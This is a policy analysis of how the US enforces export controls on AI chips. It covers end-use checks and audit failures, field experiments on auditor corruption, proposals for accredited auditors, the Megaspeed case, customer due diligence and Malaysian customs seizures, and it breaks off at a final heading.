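The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. With 11 or 12 officers, that is roughly 140 checks each, or nearly three a week, and the checks cover every kind of controlled good.

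Hiring more officers won't fix delays in processing their reports in Washington. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment checs that BIS opened for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and staff had not rated and closed the other 76 on time. As a result, specialists failed to open investigative leads in five cases and left the Chinese parties in 13 cases off an internal watch list, and managers learned of these problems from the auditors.

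The inspector general's audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus found similar problems. Supporting records were missing from the central system for 111 of the 157 files it examined. Staff could not find any documents for seven checks, and one party was added to the watch list 706 days after its check closed.

When auditors noted that the programme checks less than 1 percent of exports, BIS answered that most American exports, such as grain, are outside its jurisdiction or harmless. It added that almost 20 percent of the checks related to Russia and Belarus had come back unfavourable or unverified. That is a respectable yield, but it does not explain why it would take two years to record a name.

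The bureau's will to enforce is also in dispute. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cited reports that BIS had refused to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. She also complained that licences took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS also reports 62 days but compares it with 60 in 2024, before the current administration. In May 2026 the bureau made a further decision that more inspectors would not have changed. It allowed Chinese-owned companies abroad that had bought chips without a required licence to keep running them until further notice, as FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) points out.

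### Experiments on inspection where officials are corrupt

Economists have tested ways of keeping inspectors honest in factories, road works and clinics. The closest match to chip audits is from Gujarat, India, where certain polluting plants had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The state regulator certified the auditors and could revoke their certification.

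Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

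Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the values the auditors reported were just under the limit, which suggests that some auditors had never taken a reading. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. In response, plants cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

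Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and back-checks together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested the simpler approach of auditing everyone. The study covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In a random selection of them, Olken raised the chance of a central government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent. Engineers then dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Telling villages that they would definitely be audited reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 percent. Inviting more villagers to public meetings about the accounts had little effect on average.

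Most of the losses persisted even when officials knew that auditors were coming, partly because the auditors mainly found procedural faults that seldom led to punishment. In the audited villages, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives. With chips, a local official might similarly stop taking cash and instead ask the data centre to hire his nephew.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt to reduce frequent absence among government nurses in Rajasthan. Nurses at randomly chosen centres had to stamp a register several times a day with a tamper-proof time clock. A charity collected the records, and the district health administration promised to dock the pay of the worst absentees. At first, these nurses were present about 60 percent of the time, roughly double the rate elsewhere.

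Then the administration began to approve more and more "exempt days", when a nurse had an official reason to be away. After about 18 months the scheme had no effect. The clocks still worked and the charity still collected honest data, but the nurses' superiors had kept the power to excuse absences.

A second Gujarat experiment suggests that officials should have some discretion. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan doubled the inspection rate for a random half of 960 plants and made the regulator choose the extra visits by lottery. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator's staff chose for themselves, they concentrated on the plants they suspected of being dirtiest. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimate that such visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A regulator that used its discretion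 to avoid violators, rather than to find them as this one did, would presumably do worse than a lottery.

China's central government took people out of air-pollution measurement by replacing readings handled by local officials with automatic ones sent directly to Beijing. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu studied 654 monitoring stations during this change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?* (2022). The change wasn't randomised, but cities switched on different dates, so the researchers could compare the days just before and after each switch. Reported levels of coarse particulates jumped by 35 percent and stayed up, because the earlier local readings had been too low.

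Automatic monitors can also be cheated. In 2017 a court in Xi'an jailed environmental officials who had stuffed cotton yarn into air samplers.

### Accredited auditors for AI chips

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, proposes a system close to the original Gujarat one, but with better supervision. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a private auditor, which would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their audit plans and penalise auditors that failed to carry out those plans. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, manufacturers and start-ups could compete for the work. BIS could introduce the scheme through licence conditions or by exempting audited exports from a licence requirement.

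The paper estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips, with larger sites visited more often, would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price, which works out to about $3,000 per inspection. Auditors might find cheaper methods. BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

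The cost looks trivial, and the scheme would grow with the market, unlike BIS's budget. But the importer hires the auditor. Gujarat's plants also hired their own auditors, and state certification did not keep those auditors honest.

A rough calculation shows how much assignment could matter. If the chance of detection is the same every month, 95 percent over six months implies about 39 percent a month. Suppose that half of the accredited auditors would take a bribe, and that an honest one always notices missing chips. If importers choose their auditors, smugglers look for the corrupt half, and the chance of detection falls towards zero. If BIS assigns each site one auditor at random and keeps it there, half of the smugglers get an honest auditor, and the chance is about 48 percent. If BIS draws a new auditor for every visit, one honest visitor is enough, and the chance becomes

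$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.39}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.73$$

The auditors are equally corrupt in all three cases.

BIS could therefore keep most of the proposal but assign the auditors itself and pay them a fixed fee from a fund that importers finance. Aarne and Grunewald want auditors to compete because competition would push them to innovate. But when importers choose their auditors, auditors also compete by being lenient. BIS could keep the benefit of competition by giving more work to the firms whose findings hold up on a second check.

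That requires back-checks, in which BIS officers repeat some of the inspections. Repeating 20 percent would take 168 visits a year for every million chips, equal to about 9 percent of the end-use checks that BIS completed in 2025. This is feasible with 25 officers abroad, but it would have been hard with 11. The results would have to be kept in a better case system than one in which nobody notices an unfinished check.

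In a data centre, the equivalent of the nurses' exempt days would be an inspection postponed because a hall is closed for maintenance, a customer has confidential work, or a government tenant has security clearance. Some of these reasons will be genuine, but if the importer or a friendly ministry can grant postponements, the biggest smugglers will get the most. An office that has no dealings with the site should decide on each request, and any postponed visit should take place within days. BIS could also publish how many postponements each operator gets. The same rules would have to apply in Washington, where the White House may grant an exemption during a trade negotiation.

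Inspectors should keep some freedom to follow their suspicions, given the second Gujarat result. A sensible compromise would be to assign some visits by a lottery that nobody can influence and let BIS direct the rest. In a host state with a strong informal network, the lottery should decide a larger share of the visits.

The body that accredits the auditors also needs oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, which concerns audits of AI companies' safety practices, recommends an overseer modelled on the American regulator of company auditors, with many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. For chips, the overseer would be BIS, and a supplier is already calling its officials about an ongoing case.

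BIS has some relevant experience. Aarne and Grunewald compare the administrative work to that of its Validated End-User programme, under which it vets foreign buyers in advance, reads their periodic reports and arranges visits. The November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre version of that programme, as Holland & Knight note, so anyone building on it would have to restore part of it first.

### How far the results carry over

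No one has run a comparable trial with AI chips. The Gujarat results are encouraging, but data centres differ from dye works in ways that could make the same approach work better or worse.

An engineer who returned to a factory in Gujarat after an audit would find the same plant, but servers can leave overnight, or arrive for the inspection and leave again. A back-check a month later might therefore provide little evidence of whether the first auditor lied. It would have to follow quickly and without warning, and the inspectors would need to record which machines they saw. On the other hand, inspectors can establish definitively whether a server with a given serial number is in the rack, whereas pollution varies from hour to hour, so an auditor can always blame the weather or the production schedule for a discrepancy.

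The amount of money in smuggling is the bigger worry. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites one reported order for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $120 million, and estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three cases. One percent of the value of that order would pay for 400 inspections at $3,000 each.

Suppose a back-check exposes a corrupt auditor 20 percent of the time. An auditor who cares only about money will take a $1 million bribe unless exposure would cost more than $5 million. A multinational inspection company has that much to lose, but the employee it sends to Johor doesn't, and a small local firm might close and reopen under another name. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors usually have far less capital than the companies they examine, which limits how large a fine they can pay. Sending two inspectors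 from different firms would help, since the smuggler would have to find and bribe both.

Gujarat's regulator invited the researchers in and helped run the experiment, but a trade ministry that doesn't want to know where the servers are may never agree to a trial. Even a good result from a willing country would therefore be weak evidence about unwilling ones.

BIS could still learn a good deal from a pilot. It could let importers choose the auditor at a random half of licensed sites, assign auditors itself at the rest, and back-check both groups in the same way. Diversion may be too rare to measure, but back-checks could also find false reports at sites where no chips were smuggled. Within months, they would expose auditors who described racks they never looked at.

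### Whether a host state should accept foreign inspectors

Malaysia and Singapore already decline to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and their officials may see a locally paid auditor with American accreditation as an American inspector. Auditors could also see commercial secrets, and Washington could change what they look for without consulting anyone. Officials with something to hide will raise the same objections, but the objections may still be sound.

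The usual reply is that nobody has to buy American chips. The buyer agrees to inspections as a condition of the sale, and one who refuses loses only future supply. This answers the buyer better than the host government, which has not agreed to anything and could forbid the visits under its own secrecy or data laws. The choice is also not very free when one country controls most of the supply and, as the Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the November rule, may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

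Washington would have a stronger case if it gave the host state something in return. It could accredit local firms, let host officials attend the audits, and share the auditors' findings. Malaysia's trade minister would then get the importers' names he has been asking for. His ministry should receive the information only after each visit, because advance notice would let an informal network prepare.

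Pressure on companies can secure inspections that host governments would otherwise block. China's commerce ministry arranges American end-use checks there, and for years it allowed few of them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a host government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would go on a list of unverified parties, and after another 60 days it could go on the Entity List. Post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in that period, which must explain part of the increase, but fiscal year 2020, which began before the pandemic, had only 84 checks.

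BIS would need access to the auditors' own files as well as to the data centre. American regulators spent more than a decade trying to inspect the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. The Chinese government refused on grounds of sovereignty and state secrets, and agreed in 2022 only when the companies faced removal from American stock exchanges.

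## Checking the buyer before chips are sold

An inspector can confirm that servers are in the hall where the buyer promised to put them, but finding out whether the buyer is a front for somebody else is mainly the seller's job. The best time to check is before delivery, because the seller can still withhold chips that the buyer wants. American law has mostly left the details of this check to sellers, who can be tempted not to ask questions because their liability for a diversion depends largely on what they knew.

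### What counts as knowing

The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge broadly. A seller "knows" that chips will be diverted if it is certain of this or aware of a high probability of it. Investigators may infer that awareness from facts that the seller consciously disregarded or wilfully avoided. Warning signs that create a duty to ask are what BIS calls red flags. Avellar and Grunewald give as examples an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs and a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. The ban on avoiding knowledge, or "self-blinding", would cover a manager telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about what the chips are for.

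BIS puts no percentage on "high probability". Suppose that 5 in 100 new buyers plan a diversion, that 60 percent of those pay through an undeclared third party, and that 10 percent of honest buyers do the same. One such payment raises the chance of diversion from 5 to 24 percent, which is a good reason to ask questions. If the buyer shows a second, independent red flag that is just as telling, the odds of diversion become

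$$\frac{5}{95} \times \frac{60}{10} \times \frac{60}{10} \approx 1.9$$

or about 65 percent. A seller that ships anyway will have trouble claiming ignorance.

If the sale were instead in a country where honest firms also use stand-in directors and pay through a cousin's company, and 40 percent of them showed each red flag, the same two flags would raise the chance of diversion only to about 11 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. A seller who rejects every buyer with a red flag will turn away most of the honest ones, while a seller who gets used to the flags will end up supplying smugglers. Sellers need evidence that honest buyers can easily produce and dishonest ones can't.

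### The steps of a customer check

The seller starts by checking the company's full name, registration number, address and date of incorporation against the official register. It also screens the company and its directors against the Entity List and other American blacklists. A recent incorporation date can be a warning sign. In August 2025 prosecutors charged the operators of ALX Solutions, a California company, with exporting AI chips to China. The company was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for those chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. A name that suggests an unrelated business can also be a warning sign, as with Janford Realtor, the alleged front company that ordered the processors in another case.

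The seller then identifies the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The seller asks for the shareholders and their percentages, then asks the same about any shareholder that is itself a company, until it has traced ownership to individuals. Ownership can determine whether a sale needs a licence, since the 2023 requirement also applies to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

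The seller then checks where the money comes from. In the ALX case, about $1 million allegedly came from a company in China and additional money came from others in mainland China and Hong Kong, but none came from the listed end users. Loans matter as much as payments because a creditor who can seize the servers has some say over who uses them.

A buyer's line of business should explain its order. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak on its own, because a smuggler can set up a company with a plausible trade. A company that claims to be a cloud provider, for example, could justify buying almost any number of chips, though the seller can at least test the claim by trying to rent computing power from it.

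Power and floor space are harder to fake. Nvidia's GB300 chips usually come in racks of 72 that draw roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts each. An order for 7,200 chips fills 100 racks and needs about 13 or 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, so the buyer should have a lease and an electricity contract to match. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists a lack of power, cooling or space as a sign of diversion. But a data center with enough power may already be full of somebody else's machines, so the seller has to ask the landlord what the buyer has reserved.

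The seller also needs the names of the intended users and should contact the largest ones directly. The November 2026 rule puts a similar duty on data centres.

The last thing to check is the buyer's political ties, because the seller wants to know which official could later refuse an inspector entry. Such ties needn't disqualify a buyer, since most large businesses in a small country have some. The seller should also check whether any of its own executives, or anyone in its own government, would lose out if it turned the buyer down.

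### Bad registers, nominees and national champions

Many company registers record whatever the applicant writes, and a clerk may change an entry for a fee, so an extract shows only that somebody filed a form. The seller should give more weight to people with their own money at stake, such as the landlord, the electricity company and the insurer, and should contact them directly instead of accepting copies of documents from the buyer. Automated screening services don't solve the problem because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, they can miss a concealed owner if their data are incomplete or out of date.

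Nominees are people who lend their names as directors or shareholders. Using them is legal in many places, and the reason is often ordinary, such as a law that requires a local director. The seller therefore has to find out who controls the company, including who can sign for its bank account, who guaranteed its loan, and who could sell the servers. If the director can't answer a technical question, such as one about the cooling system, the seller should ask to meet someone who can.

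A favoured national firm's ownership may be no secret, but nobody in the country will give evidence against it, and refusing to sell to it might lose the seller every other contract there. More documents won't help. The seller can insist on audit rights and a right to suspend deliveries before the first shipment, as Morrison Foerster advise. A local court may not enforce the seller's rights afterwards, but the seller can always stop supplying. A licence requirement also helps, because sales staff can blame Washington for the refusal. That works only if Washington is willing to refuse, and it has already let unnamed Emirati companies receive chips without individual licences.

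### Megaspeed from 2015 to 2025

Megaspeed did most of its paperwork in Singapore, which has one of the world's better company registers. The company started there in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* traces its history through the register. In March 2023 it took its present name, and its shares passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who was a director and the managing director of Megaspeed from that month until November. In November, a newly created company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner. The only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whose whereabouts are unclear.

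*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes a headquarters in a curved glass skyscraper with views over Marina Bay. But when a Straits Times reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm was using it.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, traced the ownership further and found a web of ultimate beneficial owners that "may have ties" to China. That is a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't show that there is a Chinese parent company. The 2023 requirement depends on where a parent company has its headquarters, so on a literal reading it might not apply even if a Chinese citizen held the shares personally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule is broader. It requires chip exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by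 "persons" in China and other embargoed countries.

In 2024 Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year.

Reuters later obtained Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes two of the entries involving Apex: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system. If the systems were similar, the deposit was close to the full price, and Alibaba's subsidiary was paying for most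 of the hardware in advance. A seller who checked only Megaspeed's shareholders would not have found such prepayment.

Alibaba's money was not evidence of a crime, since Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad in most cases until November 2026. Reuters found nothing in the records that showed hardware reaching China or identified the final users. But the money does make Megaspeed's description of itself as a cloud company rather unconvincing. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Alibaba as the company's primary customer. The reviewers could not get access to any Megaspeed service to test.

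Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 to November 2025, more than any other buyer in South-east Asia, according to Bloomberg's review of trade records. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts the total at more than 136,000 processors.

The US Commerce Department had already opened its inquiry in 2024. In June 2025, the month of Nvidia's "no sell" decision, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed. They interviewed Alice Huang, whom the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describe as the company's chief executive. The departments have not published the check's findings.

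### Deliveries after the "no sell" decision

Nvidia says its ban covered all sales and shipments to Megaspeed and remains in place, except for spare parts that Commerce has allowed. But Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The New York Times found in shipping records that more than $800 million of hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. The two totals probably overlap.

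Nvidia has not explained the shipments, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Some could have come from orders placed before June, or from server builders who didn't know about the block, which Nvidia disclosed only in November 2026. The block would have stopped very little if it named only Megaspeed and not its subsidiaries. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the subsidiaries were covered.

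Nvidia's own checks don't inspire much confidence either. Bloomberg found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, then said in December that it had since checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Unless they were still in boxes, the 17,544 chips alone would fill about 244 racks and draw some 33 megawatts, which a landlord would notice.

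Accounts also differed on who ran the customer, Megaspeed. Nvidia told The New York Times in late 2025 that Alice Huang was a sales executive. The personal schedule of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed her as "Megaspeed chairwoman", and Singapore's home affairs ministry says she was chief executive, chairperson and a key controller. After she stopped being managing director in 2023, a seller could not have learned her role from the company register.

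Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. This matters to the customer check because an employee who wanted to refuse Megaspeed would have been refusing a company close to the boss. A month after the block, his schedule included a dinner with Megaspeed executives and a separate hour with her. It is unclear whether he kept either appointment, and nobody has shown that he intervened in the check. He told House lawmakers that he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information. Some American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

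### What the blacklisting decided

On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List. It was unclear how many of the seven were Malaysian. The Straits Times counted three as Malaysia-based, but NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry recognised only two as Malaysian, though it told data centres to avoid all seven. The third, PT Megaspeed International, has a name beginning with "PT", the prefix for an Indonesian limited company.

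BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. It can make this judgement about risk without proving that any chip went to China. As of early December 2026, prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing and says an American law firm will count its processors and review its compliance. Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

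Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the listing does. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends American jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods when the listed company is buying them. McGuire argues that without it the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced processors wherever they come from. This is convincing for the best chips, which needed a licence for Malaysia and Singapore from 19 November regardless of the listing. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse that licence. McGuire's point still holds for weaker foreign-made chips that no other rule covers.

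The listing also doesn't take back anything Megaspeed already has. Its machines may gradually become harder to keep running, since American spare parts now need a licence too. Shipments already on their way could continue for 30 days.

### The affiliates rule

BIS had to name all seven companies because the Affiliates Rule, which would extend a listing to companies at least half owned by listed ones, is still suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury's sanctions practice. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains how to count ownership. Listed owners' stakes are added together, so a company with two listed shareholders at 30 and 25 percent is covered. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule also covers the third, even though the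 listed company indirectly owns only a quarter of it. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Under a trade truce with the same end date, the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will automatically take effect again unless BIS acts again.

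Exporters cannot be sure what they must do while the rule is suspended. The rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, which requires a seller who knows that a customer has a listed owner to find out the size of the stake. The law firm Crowell & Moring says this duty continues despite the suspension. But the suspension covers the rule's changes to Part 732 of the regulations, which contains the list of red flags, so the better reading may be that Red Flag 29 is suspended too. A cautious seller would ask anyway, because ignoring a listed shareholder could look like self-blinding.

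The rule would probably not have stopped Megaspeed, even if it had been in force throughout. Nobody has publicly identified a listed company that owned half of Megaspeed before November 2026. The rule is based on shareholdings, so it would not have covered Apex's influence as a lender with a claim on everything Speedmatrix owned. It would help more from now on, because it would cover any new subsidiary that Megaspeed or Swiftdata sets up. But in a country with bad registers, the seller would be calculating ownership percentages from the buyer's own figures.

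### Limits, deposits and audits

A purchase limit would let a new customer buy only so many chips until an inspector had seen the first batch installed. Megaspeed became the largest Nvidia buyer in the region less than three years after changing its name, and a limit would have slowed it down. The limit has to apply to the whole corporate group, or each subsidiary gets its own allowance. It would also miss small orders. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for only $1.7 million. A legitimate data centre may also need all its racks at once, which would give a favoured firm a plausible argument for an exemption.

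A deposit could make diversion unprofitable. The buyer would leave money with an independent holder and lose it if the chips went missing. If a smuggler makes an extra $20,000 on each chip and inspectors catch 95 percent of diversions, a deposit of a little over $21,000 a chip removes the profit. If they catch 10 percent, the deposit has to exceed $200,000, more than four times the price of the chip. A deposit therefore can't replace inspections. It is also easier for buyers with a rich backer, as Apex's advance payments suggest, than for small honest firms.

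Sellers could cap the share of its capacity that a customer rents to Chinese companies. That would have seriously constrained a business whose main client was Alibaba. But the seller would have to rely on the customer's own figures, and a cap on renting would not stop anyone from moving the servers out of the building.

Auditing the seller's own checks fits the Megaspeed case best. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors confirm that an exporter carried out its customer checks and did not deliberately avoid learning about its customers. The exporter would file a report on each large customer, and BIS would automatically compare the reports with licences and shipment records to find customers for whom a required report is missing. If BIS had also had records from server builders and foreign customs services, the comparison might have revealed the 50,000 missing chips and the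 deliveries to a subsidiary of a blocked company while they were still going on.

An audit of customer files would miss what happens after a reseller gets the chips, because the exporter may never learn the next buyer's name. A complete file can also contain false documents, so auditors would have to telephone some of the landlords and lenders themselves. The seller needs staff to do the checks, too. According to The New York Times, about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance.

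## Stopping chips from being re-exported

Once a buyer has its servers, a customs officer is usually the last official who can keep them in the country. That officer may see the pallet for a few minutes, if at all, and otherwise relies on a form filled in by the shipper's agent.

### How a shipment gets through customs

A company can re-export servers that it properly imported, tranship them from one ship or aircraft to another, or send them through a country in transit to somewhere else. Much of this traffic uses free trade zones, fenced areas at ports and airports that the law treats as foreign soil for tax purposes. Companies can unload, store, repack and send on goods there without paying duty, and usually with less paperwork than an import needs. Servers can spend a week in a zone and leave without appearing in the import statistics.

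A freight forwarder or customs broker normally files the declaration, which lists the sender, the recipient, and the goods' description, value and classification code. Software checks it against risk rules, then clears it, asks for documents or sends the goods for inspection. An officer releases or holds the shipment.

Officers have some discretion at each of these stages. A shipment's customs code can trigger a control, but the international system has no separate code for AI servers. Heading 8471 covers computers, including laptops, and many parts fall under a different heading. An officer who accepts "computer parts" as a description of a finished server may have taken a bribe or may not know the difference.

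Most large trading countries charge no import duty on computers, so a shipper saves little tax by undervaluing a server, though a low declared value makes the box look uninteresting to customs officers. Finance ministries often judge customs services by the revenue they collect, so officers have less reason to open a box of servers when no duty is owed on it.

An informal network that controls whoever writes or can override the risk rules that select shipments for inspection doesn't need to bribe inspectors, because they never see the shipment. At the release stage, an officer may clear a shipment with a missing document on a promise that it will follow, and the aircraft leaves before it does. A minister can achieve much the same result without naming any company by ordering the airport to clear all cargo within an hour.

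Customs can sometimes check a declaration against a record that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as an airline's record of cargo weight. An eight-chip Nvidia server weighs about 130 kilograms, so thirty identical crates of that weight would be unusual for a shipment declared as small components.

### Malaysia's permit and what it leaves out

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, effective immediately, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The chips were not on the Strategic Trade Act 2010's list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on Section 12, the act's "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods. Section 12 requires anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an item will be used for a restricted activity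 to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

The announcement sounds broader than the provision behind it, Section 12, which the law firm Baker McKenzie says concerns goods that may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. A defendant could argue that Section 12 does not cover chips that a customer in Shanghai used to train a chatbot. Prosecutors can avoid some of this argument by charging a shipper with giving customs false information, a serious offence under the Customs Act according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Companies were also unsure about their duties. Within days of the announcement, the head of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government what they had to report and what counted as notification, according to The Sun's *MSIA*.

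The permit applies only to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. Johari, the trade minister, said in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported AI chips and re-exported them without using them locally (*Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*). Since July 2025 those companies would have needed a permit to send the chips out, but not to bring them in. The government therefore had no list of the chips that should be in the country. If a smuggler doesn't apply for the exit permit and nobody inspects the shipment, the government won't know that chips are missing.

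Johari conceded this gap on 1 December, when he asked for Nvidia's buyer list. According to The Straits Times, he wanted the names so officials could create records and monitor whether the equipment later left the country. A planned disclosure law for data centres is meant to fill part of the gap.

The admission is still a little strange, because importers have to file a customs declaration even when they need no permit. The trade also showed up in aggregate figures. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent in a year, Tom's Hardware reported at the time. Malaysia seems to lack a way to pick out the AI servers. Countries can add their own digits to the international customs codes, so Malaysia could create a code for AI servers and require importers to enter each machine's serial number. Johari has said the country has 117 approved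 data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini. Customs could query any large delivery of AI servers to an address that doesn't belong to one of them.

### The 2026 seizures and the shipments in trade records

On 5 June 2026 customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The papers listed them as "computer components". According to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026), the servers were worth about 52.9 million ringgit and were bound for another Asian country. Customs is investigating the case under Section 12.

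On 15 October, customs seized 30 servers in the same zone. They had come from one Asian country and were leaving for another without a permit, and officials would not name either country, according to the Associated Press (2026). The shipment was worth about $12.2 million. Each server was worth more than twice as much as those seized in June, perhaps because it held newer chips.

Customs blames both shipments on the syndicate it links to at least five cases. The two seizures were together worth 102.4 million ringgit, so the other cases were either small or took the total well above the 100 million that customs has given. The syndicate kept returning to the same airport, so it presumably expected to get through. It may have done so before, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

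Customs also has reasons unrelated to American policy to open such boxes. Five days after finding the 72 servers, it intercepted 4,760 vape cartridges hidden inside computer casings and declared as computer spare parts. The cartridges were suspected of containing methamphetamine.

In trade data from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China without being stopped. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one good server. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so its total leaves out shipments where the chips were disguised. Some of the Malaysian shipments may have been legal under Malaysian law, since the permit requirement began only in July 2025.

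### The rack that reached Shanghai

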